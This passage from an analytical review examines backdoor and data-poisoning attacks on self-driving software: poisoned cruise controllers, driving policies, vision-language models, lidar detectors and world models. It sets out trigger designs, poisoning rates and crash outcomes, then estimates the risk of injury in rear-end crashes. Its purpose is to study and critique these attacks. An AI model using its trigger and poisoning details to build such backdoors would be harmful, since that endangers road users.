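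The researchers report 140 simulations in total, so each percentage comes from a small number of runs. The lower rates would match 12 and 28 crashes out of 36 if the attacker's acceleration increased in steps of 0.5 m/s² at each speed and distance. None of the cars had emergency braking or could make evasive manoeuvres.

The crash at the start of this article involved the LQR controller, with the attacker's acceleration limited to 2.5 m/s². The trigger frequency was 0.55 radians per second, or one cycle about every 11 seconds. The attacker braked first, and the two cars behind it slowed too. When the attacker sped up again after 5.5 seconds, the middle car did the same, but the victim kept braking until second 7 and fell behind. The victim then accelerated to catch up and was still accelerating when the attacker braked again at second 11. The victim hit the middle car at a closing speed of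 19.48 km/h, or 5.4 m/s.

Because the attacker drove on undamaged, they would have nothing to claim for, so the motive behind the insurance attack doesn't apply here.

The manoeuvre in this crash was larger than the slight acceleration of a nearby vehicle that Burbano and colleagues mention as an example of a trigger. If the attacker's acceleration followed a smooth wave with a peak of 2.5 m/s², their speed fell by about 33 km/h in under six seconds and then rose by the same amount. With a peak of 5 m/s² and the same timing, a car would slow from 72 km/h almost to a standstill and then return to its original speed. Other drivers would notice that, and the driver of the middle car would probably remember it. In *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis*, by contrast, Li, Wang and colleagues describe a simulated case in which the lead vehicle reached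 the trigger by slowing by at most 2.5 km/h over ten seconds.

The gaps between cars in the CARLA tests also favoured the attacker. Real cruise controllers usually keep a time gap, so the distance grows with speed. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, report that researchers ruled out a constant distance in the mid-1990s because it makes a line of cars unstable. They also report that the international standard for ACC recommends a time gap of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. A distance of 15 metres is 0.75 seconds at 72 km/h and 0.52 seconds at 104 km/h. Four of the six combinations of speed and distance in the tests fall below the standard's range. At 104 km/h, a car set to 2.2 seconds would stay 64 metres back, and a swing that used up 15 metres would still leave 49 metres.

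The rates of 33%, 78% and 100% therefore apply to a car that follows closely, and a car with a normal time gap would probably crash less often.

### Imprecise driving, small robots and steering

A human attacker couldn't reproduce a computed manoeuvre exactly. To simulate this, Burbano and colleagues added random errors at every time step to the attacker's acceleration, which peaked at 5 m/s² in these runs. Errors of up to 0.6 m/s² in either direction did not change the number of crashes. Errors of up to 1 m/s² reduced it to about 60% of its original value. The manoeuvres that still worked had most of their energy at the trigger frequency, a larger share than in those that failed.

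The attack therefore tolerates some rough driving, but the noise test covered only errors that change at random from moment to moment, which partly cancel out. It did not measure how often the attack would fail if the driver kept the wrong rhythm for a whole cycle.

The same researchers also tested the attack on two small robotic cars in their laboratory. The victim car followed the attacker, using lidar to measure the distance between them and adjust its speed, and a camera to stay on a straight path. Both travelled at about 1 m/s, with following distances between 0.7 and 1.5 metres. When the attacker varied its speed by up to 0.25 m/s, the backdoored victim hit it in 50% of trials. When the variation was up to 0.5 or 0.75 m/s, the victim hit it in every trial. A car with a clean controller never crashed.

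These tests were small, with three runs for each attack, and there was no third car, so the backdoored car hit the attacker. They show that the effect still occurs with real sensors, motors and delays. The time gaps of 0.7 to 1.5 seconds were also closer to those of real cruise control than the simulator's were. But a collision between toy-sized vehicles at walking pace provides little evidence about a two-tonne car with tyres, brakes and a driver.

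The mechanism also works for steering. In another CARLA test, patches on the road made the victim's estimate of the lane centre swing from side to side at the trigger frequency. The car with a poisoned PID controller put 62% of its width over the lane line, and the car with a poisoned LQR put 43% over. Cars with clean controllers did not cross the line, but only because the researchers had chosen a disturbance just strong enough to bring a clean car to it.

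### How this differs from commanding acceleration outright

Someone who replayed the record of a ring-road crash could point to the moment when Wang and colleagues' neural network gave the wrong command.

A poisoned PID or LQR controller multiplies the errors by the same fixed gains all the time, and each command looks like a plausible reaction to the current gap. The victim car in the CARLA crash accelerated after falling behind and braked after getting close, but it did both too strongly and too late. The fault becomes visible only over several seconds of driving.

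This attack also took more than 11 seconds to cause a crash after the trigger, compared with about a second on the ring road, and there was a visible wobble before the impact. An attentive driver would have much more time to switch the system off.

Another difference is that the response is gradual. In these controllers, doubling all the errors doubles the command, so a gentle version of the rhythm produces a small wobble and a strong version produces a crash. This fits the finding that crash rates rose as the attacker drove harder. The poisoned controller matches the clean one while errors are small and diverges from it as they grow. Because it doesn't switch from normal to hostile behaviour at any boundary, Wang and colleagues' definition of a backdoor fits it loosely.

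The lack of a boundary should make the flaw easier to find by accident. A sharp peak in the gain usually means weak damping, and a weakly damped car keeps speeding up and slowing down after any disturbance, such as another driver cutting in. In a simple spring-and-damper model, a peak gain of 5.2 at a ten-second rhythm means that these swings take about 16 seconds to shrink by two-thirds. A test driver might well notice them, even though an automated search for dangerous manoeuvres found almost no crashes. Stop-and-go traffic could also contain the trigger rhythm by chance. Burbano and colleagues didn't test long stretches of naturally uneven traffic, so the rate of accidental crashes is unknown.

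### Commercial cruise control amplifies speed changes too

Some cars on sale amplify speed changes even without an attacker. Traffic engineers call a line of vehicles string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from one car to the next, and string unstable if the disturbance can grow. A string-stable car has a gain of at most 1 at every frequency.

Manufacturers keep their algorithms secret, so researchers fit a simple rule to measurements from the road. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, used this one for a 2015 luxury electric car:

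$$a = k_1\,(s - \eta - h v) + k_2\,(v_{\text{lead}} - v)$$

The follower's acceleration a depends on the gap s, its own speed v and the lead vehicle's speed. The constant η is the gap at a standstill, and h is the time gap. The first gain corrects the distance and the second matches the speed. A car that follows this rule is string stable if:

$$k_2 h + \tfrac{1}{2} k_1 h^2 \ge 1$$

With the gains and time gaps fitted to that car, the left side is 0.24 at the shortest following setting and 0.47 at the longest, so both are unstable. The condition also shows why a longer time gap helps. With the gains of the shortest setting, the car would need a time gap of about 1.9 seconds instead of 0.5 to be stable.

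The growth per car is small, but it compounds. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues reported in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) that all seven 2018 models they tested were string unstable at both the shortest and longest following-distance settings. They then drove seven identical cars in a line behind a lead vehicle that slowed from 80 to 71 km/h. Each car braked harder than the one in front. The last one slowed by about 40 km/h, roughly four times the lead vehicle's drop, at which point its cruise control reached its minimum speed and handed control back to the driver.

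Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021), in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, tested ten cars of different makes on a track in Hungary at 30 to 60 km/h. A disturbance more than doubled between the first of these cars and the last at the shortest following-distance setting, but shrank by almost half at the longest. On a second track, a change of slope started a traffic wave even though the lead vehicle held a constant speed. In one run at the shortest setting, the first following car slowed to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10 km/h, and the last two came very close together.

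Burbano and colleagues exploited a pattern in which the leading car slows down, speeds up and slows down again. According to Ciuffo and colleagues, this pattern also created the greatest danger of rear-end collisions when Knoop and colleagues took seven partly automated cars from four makers on a trip of almost 500 km on public roads.

A single car using adaptive cruise control (ACC) can either enlarge or damp a speed change by the car ahead. In *Car-following behavior characteristics of adaptive cruise control vehicles based on empirical experiments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) put two identical ACC cars behind a human driver and found that the first ACC car's effect depended on the following setting, the speed and how the driver in front behaved. Speed changes grew more between the first ACC car and the second than between the human driver and the first, which suggests that cars far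 back in a long line would have to brake very hard.

Commercial adaptive cruise control (ACC) is string unstable mainly because it reacts slowly. Ciuffo and colleagues estimate that commercial systems take 1 to 1.5 seconds to respond. In that time the gap to a braking car shrinks, so the following car has to brake harder than the one ahead, and the car behind it has to respond to a larger disturbance. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the slow response to manufacturers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride. *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) still treats commercial ACC as string unstable, although it relies on earlier measurements.

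Readers can use these measurements to compare the backdoored controllers with ordinary cars. Where researchers measured growth along a whole line of cars, the table gives the average growth per car.

| System | Result | Growth per car |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored LQR, simulated | Peak gain of 14.31 dB | 5.2 |
| Backdoored PID, simulated | Peak gain of 3.3 dB | 1.5 |
| Seven identical 2018 cars, shortest setting | 10 km/h drop grew to 40 km/h | 1.2 |
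| 2015 electric car, shortest setting | Peak gain of 1.25 dB | 1.15 |
| 2015 electric car, longest setting | Peak gain of 0.386 dB | 1.05 |
| Ten cars of different makes, shortest setting | More than doubled over nine cars | At least 1.08 |
| Ten cars of different makes, longest setting | Almost halved over nine cars | About 0.93 |

The comparison is rough because a peak gain and a measured drop in speed are different quantities, but the poisoned LQR amplifies a disturbance about as much as eight of the 2018 cars in a row. The poisoned PID is much closer to ordinary products, roughly matching two of those cars. An engineer who measured its gain of 1.5 might attribute it to poor tuning.

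The length of each swing is another clue. At its shortest setting, the 2015 electric car enlarged only swings that took longer than about 18 seconds per cycle, most strongly at 31 seconds. According to the fitted rule, it would shrink an 11-second swing like the one in the CARLA crash by about a quarter. A strong peak at 11 seconds would therefore be unusual for that model, though other cars may behave differently.

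This also affects the three-car attack, because the middle car has to pass on the attacker's speed swings. The 2015 electric car would weaken them, so the attacker would have to accelerate and brake harder. A middle car that amplifies swings at the trigger frequency would help the attacker even if no one had tampered with it.

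## Backdoors in driving policies, perception and end-to-end models

The backdoored controllers described so far received correct measurements and issued a bad command. A car with a working controller can crash in the same way if the software it relies on picks the wrong manoeuvre or fails to report the vehicle ahead. Researchers have planted backdoors in both kinds of software, using triggers that range from another driver's manoeuvres to a balloon. Only some of them kept the car driving after the trigger appeared and counted the outcomes. Others checked the software's output on recorded images or sensor data, so their tests could not produce a collision.

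### A nearby car's sequence of manoeuvres

The trigger in *Stop-and-Go* was a momentary combination of two speeds and a gap. In *Don't Watch Me* (Yu and Liu, 2022), the trigger is a sequence of moves that a nearby car makes over a few seconds. The car speeds up, holds its speed and slows down, and on some roads it also changes lanes. Each move is normal driving, but the backdoor responds only if the car makes all of them in order, starting from a particular position relative to the victim.

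The attacker backdoors a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy receives the positions, speeds and headings of the automated car and up to six vehicles around it, and picks one of five decisions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. A separate controller, which the attacker does not modify, turns the decision into steering and throttle. After the trigger, the policy picks decisions that cause a crash, such as speeding up when the car is already close to the one ahead.

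Yu and Liu ran the backdoored policy in a driving simulator on a four-lane highway, on a two-way road where it had to overtake through the oncoming lane, and on a roundabout. It crashed after every trigger on the highway and the two-way road, and after 98.5% of triggers on the roundabout. The average time from trigger to crash ranged from 1.8 to 4.4 seconds across the three roads. Without a trigger, the backdoored policy's average reward stayed within 3.1% of the clean policy's.

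These rates apply to only one of the three network designs that Yu and Liu attacked. One had a memory of earlier moments, and another had an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to the vehicles that matter most for the car's next move. The third had both. Yu and Liu tested two triggers on the highway.

| Network design | Highway, first trigger | Highway, second trigger | Two-way road | Roundabout |
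|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 4% | 5% | 0% | 31% |
| Memory only | 39% | 33% | 64% | 79% |
| Memory and attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |

A policy without memory can't recognise a sequence. The design with both features also drove best before any tampering, crashing in 4% of ordinary highway runs, compared with 14% for the design with memory only. The features that helped it follow traffic also helped it learn the trigger.

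The attention-only row is a rough control for whether the trigger manoeuvres are dangerous in themselves, since Yu and Liu give no crash rate for clean policies facing them. The attention-only policy faced the same manoeuvres and hardly ever crashed on the highway or the two-way road. On the roundabout it crashed after 31% of triggers, but it also crashed in 36% of roundabout runs without an attack.

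This experiment counts a crash with any vehicle, in any direction, as a success, so the 100% is not a rate of rear-end collisions. The clearest forward collision happened on the two-way road, where the attacker drives two cars ahead of the victim. In the run that Yu and Liu plot, the victim hits the car between it and the attacker. The cars were arranged the same way in the *BADControl* crash.

The highway crashes are harder to classify. The victim averaged almost 30 m/s there, while the human-driven cars travelled at about 24 m/s. The training reward favoured a time gap of at least 1.2 seconds, which is 36 metres at 30 m/s. At a steady speed, the victim would need six seconds to close that gap, but the crashes happened after about two and a half seconds. The victim must have been following closer than 36 metres, or have hit a car that was slowing down or driving in the next lane.

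### Two cars as the trigger

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used the paths of two cars as the trigger. In one version, both cars pass the victim at once, one on each side. In the others, one car overtakes while the second passes or brakes.

The attacked driving agents learned from a fixed set of recorded drives instead of by practice, and the researchers tampered with 10% of that data. The paper describes the agents as end-to-end because they output steering and throttle directly, but their input was a list of distances, speeds and route information from the simulator, not camera images.

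The two target actions are a sudden left turn and sudden braking, neither of which is a forward collision. The turn can take the car into the roadside, and the braking mainly endangers whoever is behind.

Chen and colleagues tested the agents in the simulator and counted the runs in which the car failed to reach its destination. With the left turn as the target action and both cars passing at once, the victim failed in every run on all three maps. When the trigger involved a braking car, the failure rate was 90% on the easiest map, 73% on the middle one and 56% on the hardest, compared with 0%, 23% and 18% for a clean agent. With sudden braking as the target action, the rates ranged from 53% to 100%, but these aren't crash rates, because a car that stops and stays put also fails to arrive.

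The agents control the throttle, so sudden acceleration would presumably work as a target action too. Chen and colleagues did not test it.

Chen and colleagues measured how often the trigger occurs by chance, which the studies of cruise controllers did not. In recordings of American traffic from 2005 and 2006, two cars passed a third one simultaneously in 0.13% of passing events, or about one in 770. They conclude that the trigger is rare in daily driving, which is true for a single car. If other vehicles pass a car 20 times a day, it would meet the trigger about every five or six weeks, but a fleet of a thousand such cars would meet it about 26 times a day. A manufacturer that investigated sudden left turns across its fleet might well find the pattern.

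The backdoor was also difficult to confine to its trigger. Agents that had not learned to ignore similar but incomplete manoeuvres, such as one car passing alone, failed in 78% to 100% of runs that included one. Extra training on such cases reduced this to between 0% and 13%. The researchers never managed to restrict the response to one passing speed, and an agent whose trigger was a pass at a single speed also reacted to passes at speeds from 25 to 80 mph.

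### A wrong forecast of the car ahead

A backdoor can also corrupt the forecasts that a planner relies on. In an example from *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023), an attacker brakes, and the backdoored model changes its forecast for another car from driving straight to changing lanes. In *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023), the attacker triggers the backdoor by driving the vehicle nearest to the automated car along a particular path, and the model then mispredicts where that vehicle will go next.

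Either error could cause a forward collision. If the lead vehicle is braking but the model forecasts that it is about to leave the lane, a planner that relies on the forecast may not brake. The controller would then follow the bad plan even though the controller itself is working correctly.

The forecast would have to stay wrong for some time to cause a crash. In the earlier example of two cars at 72 km/h with a gap of 15 metres, the lead car brakes at 3 m/s². A follower that can brake at 6 m/s² still avoids the crash if it starts within about 2.2 seconds. In that time the software receives many new measurements, all showing the lead car still in the lane. A backdoor that corrupts only one forecast would do no harm here. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* scores the attack by the error in the predicted path, which doesn't measure how often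 a planner would recover in time.

### Objects that trigger a vision-language model

Some experimental systems leave high-level driving decisions to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and replies in text. Conventional planning software then turns the reply into motion. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) backdoored two such models to respond to everyday objects such as a balloon, a football and a traffic cone. The researchers showed the backdoored model a road scene and asked for the safe action. If the object was in the picture, its answer was to accelerate suddenly or, in a second version, to brake suddenly.

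They first tested this on 1,000 driving images with the object edited in. The acceleration attack succeeded on 58% to 90% of them, depending on the object and the model. They then used real photographs, and 92 of the 100 showing a person holding a red balloon produced the advice to accelerate. The attack was more likely to fail in cluttered scenes, such as one with many parked bicycles.

Both tests ended with a text reply, and no real or simulated car acted on it. "Accelerate suddenly" doesn't specify how hard or for how long, and planning software that also receives the distance to the vehicle ahead might keep that distance anyway. Ni and colleagues mention both vehicles and pedestrians as possible victims, but the balloon photographs cover only the danger to pedestrians.

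This backdoor might also be detectable without its trigger. In the balloon test, one of the models advised sudden acceleration on 1.1% of images without a balloon. If a car asked for advice once a second, the model would wrongly advise acceleration about every 90 seconds on average. Successive views on a real drive are more alike than test images, so the errors would probably come in clusters, but a test driver would still notice them soon. The other model gave no such false advice in this test.

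Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, combined two triggers, graffiti on a wall in view of the car's cameras and a question in a different language from usual. Together, they made a smaller model produce the attacker's chosen text in 87% of triggered cases and a larger one in 90%, averaged over three levels of poisoning.

The question's language alone triggered the attack in 85% of cases on the smaller model and 95% on the larger one, compared with 30% and 12% for graffiti alone. This reliance on language makes the attack much less practical on the road. Someone outside the car can paint graffiti but has no obvious way to change the language of the question, which the driving software normally writes.

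The success rates for individual tests are all multiples of 5%, so each probably comes from about 20 triggered cases. The tests use questions about recorded driving scenes, so a harmful answer is still several steps away from a collision.

### Vehicles hidden from the detector

An attacker can more directly make a car hit the one ahead by hiding the car ahead from the software. An object detector draws a box around each road user it finds and labels it, for example as "car" or "pedestrian". *BadDet* (2022) defined several backdoors for camera-based detectors, including one that makes the detector miss an object of a chosen type near the trigger. *ODPure* (2026) distinguishes three effects: the detector gives an object the wrong label, misses it, or reports one where there is nothing.

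Failing to detect a lead vehicle is the dangerous effect. If the detector labels a car as a lorry, there is still something in the lane to brake for. If it reports a phantom vehicle, the controlled car may brake for no reason and risk a collision from behind.

Later attacks hide more objects or put fewer limits on where the trigger can be. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that makes the detector miss every object in the image. *DETOUR* (2026) discusses AnywhereDoor, an attack whose single trigger can make objects disappear from any position in the picture.

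Lidar detectors have the same weakness even though they measure distance directly, because a neural network must still identify which measured points belong to a vehicle. *MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that closely matches the crash in this article. The attacker places a physical trigger on their own vehicle, and backdoored detectors in nearby cars then miss that vehicle or draw too small a box around it. In data collected outdoors with real sensors, the attack succeeded 93.5% of the time. It also worked on detectors that combine lidar with a camera, so a second sensor gives little protection if one poisoned network processes both.

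Missing a vehicle is much more dangerous than shrinking its box. If the lead vehicle is 4.5 metres long and the detector draws a box half that length around its centre, the rear bumper appears about 1.1 metres farther away than it is. Cruise control would follow too closely by that distance, which is unlikely to cause a crash at an ordinary gap. A success rate that counts both effects therefore overstates how often the attack would seriously endanger the car ahead.

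If the lead vehicle disappears completely from the detector's output, a working controller causes the crash, because adaptive cruise control with nothing to follow returns to the speed its driver has set. Suppose a car with a set speed of 110 km/h is following 30 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 72 km/h when the detector stops reporting that vehicle. If the car accelerates at 1.5 m/s², it hits the lead vehicle after 6.3 seconds at a closing speed of 34 km/h.

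For most of that time the crash is still avoidable. If the lead vehicle reappears after three seconds, the car needs to brake at only 0.4 m/s² to avoid contact. After five seconds it needs 2.5 m/s², firm but ordinary braking. The attack must therefore keep the vehicle hidden for more than five seconds while the gap shrinks and the view of its rear changes. If the lead vehicle brakes during that time, the margin is much smaller.

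A detector processes perhaps ten scans a second, or about 50 in five seconds. If each scan had an independent 93.5% chance of missing the vehicle, the chance of missing it in all 50 would be about 3%. The true figure could be far higher, because successive scans look alike, so their errors aren't independent, and driving software may also ignore an object that it detects only once. It can't be calculated from a single-scan success rate alone.

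Parsons and Li (2026), in *Mirage*, list five earlier backdoors against lidar or combined detectors, all of which hide objects or distort their bounding boxes. Their own backdoor mainly makes the detector label pedestrians and cyclists as cars. It worked on 73% of them with 0.5% of the training data poisoned. In some cases the detector also missed the person or reported a car elsewhere in the scene. The researchers added the trigger digitally to existing lidar recordings, and they leave open whether a physical version would work. Mislabelling a cyclist as a car would be unlikely to make a following car accelerate, but it could lead to a wrong forecast of the cyclist's movement.

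### A rider missing from the predicted future

Some newer driving systems contain a video world model, which predicts the next camera images from the last few. The planning module uses the model's internal representation of the future to choose a path. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) puts a backdoor into this prediction. The trigger is an oncoming delivery rider with a particular appearance. When this rider appears in the input images, the model leaves the rider out of the future it predicts.

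The attackers poisoned only the data for the world model. The planning module learned from clean driving records, and its mistake comes entirely from the false prediction it receives. In one example, the clean system moves left to avoid the rider, while the backdoored one continues straight.

The researchers poisoned 5% of the training windows, which are short runs of consecutive images. The rider then disappeared from all four predicted images in 92.5% of tests, and the planner chose to keep going in 90.3%. Both happened in 86.2% of tests, which is the attack's end-to-end success rate. Halving the poisoning reduced that rate to 70%.

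The clean system also failed in 12.5% of the tests, so the backdoor accounts for about 74 percentage points of the 86.2%. When the clean system's world model lost the rider by mistake, its planner drove on in about two-thirds of cases, compared with 93% in the backdoored system. This supports Shuai and colleagues' explanation that the planner continues because the predicted road is clear.

Other riders could also cause the full failure, which occurred in about 25% of tests with a rider in different clothing and 31% with a bicycle of the trigger's colour. A developer who tested the system with ordinary cyclists would have a fair chance of noticing the problem.

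Shuai and colleagues ran these tests in open loop. They edited the rider into recorded video and examined the path that the planner proposed next, but no car followed it. In a closed loop, the car would follow the path, see the scene from its new position and plan again. The rider would be closer and larger each time, and might reappear in the prediction soon enough for the car to swerve or brake. The test set was also probably small, because most of the published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 80.

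*ReasonBreak* (2026) concludes that open-loop error alone can't capture an attack's effect on safety, which is why closed-loop tests are necessary. The paper covers altered inputs to driving models rather than backdoors, but a wrong output can lead to a crash in the same way. In closed-loop simulation, the successful attacks added only about three or four collisions. Because the car was already driving badly, some changes to its path hid one failure and introduced another.

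A false prediction could do more damage where the same world model is also used to check the plan. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "predictive safety illusion" for cases where a confident but wrong prediction makes a dangerous action look approved. If the rider is missing from the predicted images, a check that uses those images will approve the path straight through the rider.

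Hiding a lead vehicle in this way might be harder than hiding an oncoming rider. The rider is in view only briefly, and the planner has to react at once. A lead vehicle can stay in view for many minutes, so the model has recent images of it from almost the same angle, and the vehicle would have to be missing from one prediction after another while the car closed the gap. However, if the predictions show a clear lane, the planner may speed up, which can cause a rear-end collision.

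### Which results apply to a lead vehicle

Yu and Liu's attack is the only one in the table that has caused a collision with a lead vehicle while the software was driving, but its published success rate also includes crashes with other vehicles.

| Study | Trigger | Corrupted part | Test setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Liu | One car's sequence of manoeuvres | Driving policy | Closed-loop simulation | Crash after 98.5% to 100% of triggers, at least one into the lead vehicle |
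| Chen and colleagues | Paths of two cars | End-to-end agent | Closed-loop simulation | Car turns left or brakes, and fails to arrive in 53% to 100% of runs |
| Ni and colleagues | Everyday object | Vision-language model | Photographs | Advice to accelerate in 92% of photographs with a balloon |
| Wang, Liang and colleagues | Graffiti and a change of language | Vision-language model | Questions about recorded images | Attacker's text in 87% to 90% of cases, but 12% to 30% with graffiti alone |
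| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Physical trigger on a vehicle | Lidar and combined detectors | Outdoor sensor data | Vehicle missed or its box distorted in 93.5% of cases |
| Parsons and Li | Object added to a person or cyclist | Lidar detector | Edited lidar recordings | 73% labelled as cars |
| Shuai and colleagues | Oncoming rider of a particular appearance | Video world model | Edited video, open loop | Rider erased and car drives on in 86.2% of cases |

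The lidar attack by Chaturvedi and colleagues is the next most relevant. It hides a vehicle from the detector, and ordinary cruise control would then accelerate toward it. To convert the attack's success rate into a crash rate, researchers would have to connect the backdoored detector to a car-following system and measure how long the lead vehicle stays hidden as the gap closes.

The balloon attack produces an action that would cause a rear-end collision, but only as written advice and mostly in scenes with pedestrians. The world-model attack removes a road user from the planner's prediction, but that road user is an oncoming rider. Both attacks could plausibly extend to a lead vehicle, but their reported percentages can't be assumed to apply there. In the two-car attack by Chen and colleagues, the agents actually drove, but their hidden actions were turning and braking. Sudden braking can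 still lead to a rear-end collision, but the braking car is the one that gets hit.

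## Impact speed and injury

Rear-end crashes are common, but few of them kill anyone. US police reported 6.18 million crashes of all kinds in 2024, in which 39,254 people died and about 2.4 million were injured, according to *Quick Facts 2024* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths in 2025. Collisions between motor vehicles accounted for 71% of crashes in 2024, 79% of injuries and 43% of deaths, according to the National Safety Council's *Type of Crash*. In 2023, rear-end crashes made up about 40% of collisions between vehicles, 39% of those that caused injury and 18% of those that caused death, according to council figures reported by The Eagle, a Texas newspaper.

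Multiplying these shares gives about 1.8 million rear-end crashes a year in the United States, with 750,000 people injured and 3,000 dead. The estimate is rough because it mixes two years and treats shares of crashes as shares of people. City records also suggest that rear-end crashes are relatively mild. In Fort Worth, Texas, 2.2% of rear-end crashes between 2019 and 2023 killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 10.9% of crashes between vehicles going straight in opposite directions (*Ft Worth Safety Action Plan*, 2025).

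Rear-end crashes usually cause less severe injuries than head-on crashes, mainly because the closing speed is lower. Two cars that meet head-on at 50 km/h each close at 100 km/h, whereas a car at 50 km/h closes at 10 km/h on a car ahead that is moving at 40 km/h.

### From closing speed to delta-v

An impact is so short that tyres and brakes hardly affect it, so the two vehicles' total momentum is nearly the same before and after. This gives the delta-v of the struck vehicle, the change in its velocity during the impact:

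$$\Delta v_{\text{struck}} = (1+e)\,\frac{m_{\text{striking}}}{m_{\text{striking}}+m_{\text{struck}}}\;w$$

Here m is mass, w is the closing speed at contact, and e measures rebound, from 0 if the vehicles move on together to 1 if they bounce apart without losing energy. For the striking vehicle's delta-v, the mass in the numerator is the struck vehicle's.

If the two cars have equal masses and don't rebound, each car's change in velocity (delta-v) is half the closing speed. A coefficient of restitution of 0.2 would make delta-v 20% higher. If the masses differ, the lighter vehicle has the larger delta-v.

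Delta-v predicts injury because the seat, belt and airbag have to change the occupant's speed by about the same amount as the car's. If a car gains 24 km/h in a tenth of a second, its average acceleration is almost seven times that of gravity.

### An injury curve for rear-end crashes

Wang (2022), in *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V*, estimated for NHTSA how the risk of injury rises with delta-v. (This is Jing-Shiarn Wang, not the Wang of the ring-road study.) MAIS grades a person by their worst single injury, where 1 is minor, 2 moderate and 3 serious. For rear-end crashes, the probability of an injury of a given grade or worse is:

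$$p(D) = \frac{e^{\,a+bD}}{1+e^{\,a+bD}}$$

D is delta-v in miles per hour, and e is now the base of natural logarithms. For any injury, a is −1.8199 and b is 0.0671. For a moderate injury or worse, a is −6.1818 and b is 0.1482. For a serious injury or worse, a is −8.0329 and b is 0.1793.

The data come from a national sample of crashes between 2010 and 2015 in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Investigators recorded injury grades only for people in vehicles up to ten years old, and a computer program estimated delta-v. Wang left out people whose injury grade or delta-v was unknown. The remaining sample represents about 1.48 million people, or 41% of those in the rear-end crashes that the database covers.

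The curve combines data on occupants of the striking and struck vehicles. About two-thirds of the sample met Wang's definition of a frontal crash, so most were probably in the striking vehicle. The curve therefore describes the occupants of a backdoored car better than those of the car it hits.

The curve is also unreliable at both ends. It gives a 14% chance of injury at a delta-v of zero, which can't be the effect of the impact. One likely reason is that the sample leaves out minor bumps after which every car could drive away. Severe rear-end crashes were so rare in the data that Wang warns against using the curve above 40 mph (64 km/h). Only the curves for the milder grades fitted the data relatively well.

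### Three impacts compared

In the ring-road crash, a learned controller accelerated instead of braking, and the closing speed at contact was about 9 km/h. Burbano and colleagues measured 19.48 km/h in the simulated cruise-control crash.

The motorway case is hypothetical. Both cars start at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a gap of 30 metres. The lead car holds its speed while the follower accelerates at 3 m/s². The cars collide after √(2 × 30 / 3) = 4.5 seconds, at a closing speed of 13.4 m/s (48 km/h).

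The table assumes equal masses and no rebound.

| Case | Closing speed | Delta-v of each car | Any injury | Moderate or worse | Serious or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road (simulated) | 9.2 km/h | 4.6 km/h (2.9 mph) | 16% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Cruise control (simulated) | 19.5 km/h | 9.7 km/h (6.1 mph) | 20% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Motorway (illustration) | 48.3 km/h | 24 km/h (15 mph) | 31% | 1.9% | 0.5% |

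The risks apply to each person in either car. The 16% for the ring road is hardly above the curve's 14% at zero, and a car would seldom need towing after a crash at that speed, so the figure is a poor guide to the real risk. The increases down the table are more informative. From the ring road to the motorway, the risk of any injury roughly doubles, while the risk of a serious one rises almost ninefold.

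The estimated risk also depends heavily on the choice of curve. Wang fitted a separate curve to frontal crashes, a group that includes striking cars in rear-end collisions but also head-on crashes and cars that leave the road. At 15 mph, this curve gives a 45% chance of any injury and a 5.7% chance of a moderate or worse injury. For people in the striking car, the true risk may lie between the two curves.

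### Neck injuries and head restraints

Whiplash is the typical injury in the struck car. *Quantitative Assessment of Biomechanical Deviations in Hybrid III Dummy Response* describes how the seat pushes the pelvis and torso forward while the head lags behind. The neck bends into an S shape, with the lower part flexed forward and the upper part extended back, which strains the ligaments and joints. The paper calls the seat and a correctly adjusted head restraint the "last line of defense", because airbags and crumple zones protect less in an impact from behind. A restraint set too low or too far back lets the head lag for longer.

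Differences in seats, posture and people make delta-v a poor predictor of neck pain. *Deceleration during 'real life' motor vehicle collisions* lists 21 people in rear impacts. Eight of them had a delta-v of 8 to 11 km/h, close to the cruise-control case, and three of those eight had neck symptoms. One man had no symptoms at 37 km/h, while another had a pain score of 70 at 9 km/h. The sample is small, but it suggests that people in the striking car can be seriously hurt too, since a 37-year-old woman broke and dislocated her neck in a frontal collision with a delta-v of only 15 km/h.

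Researchers have found no speed below which a rear impact is harmless for everyone. *A multimodal approach for assessing the risk of cervical spine injury* cites an analysis of minor US crashes in which a substantial proportion of people reported neck complaints at a delta-v of 15 km/h or less. *Is Acceleration a Valid Proxy for Injury Risk*, a review of crash tests and real crashes, puts the risk of any injury above 20% even in the mildest rear impacts. Both the ring-road and cruise-control crashes are in this low range.

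This uncertainty would help someone carrying out an insurance attack. The attacker could claim a neck injury after a bump at jogging pace, and an insurer could not disprove the claim from the delta-v alone.

### Time to intervene and force of impact

If both cars start at the same speed, the time to contact t and the closing speed at contact w depend on the gap d and on a, the rate at which the closing speed grows:

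$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{a}} \qquad\qquad w = \sqrt{2ad}$$

A gap four times as long doubles both the time and the closing speed. With a follower that accelerates at 3 m/s² behind a car at constant speed, the results are:

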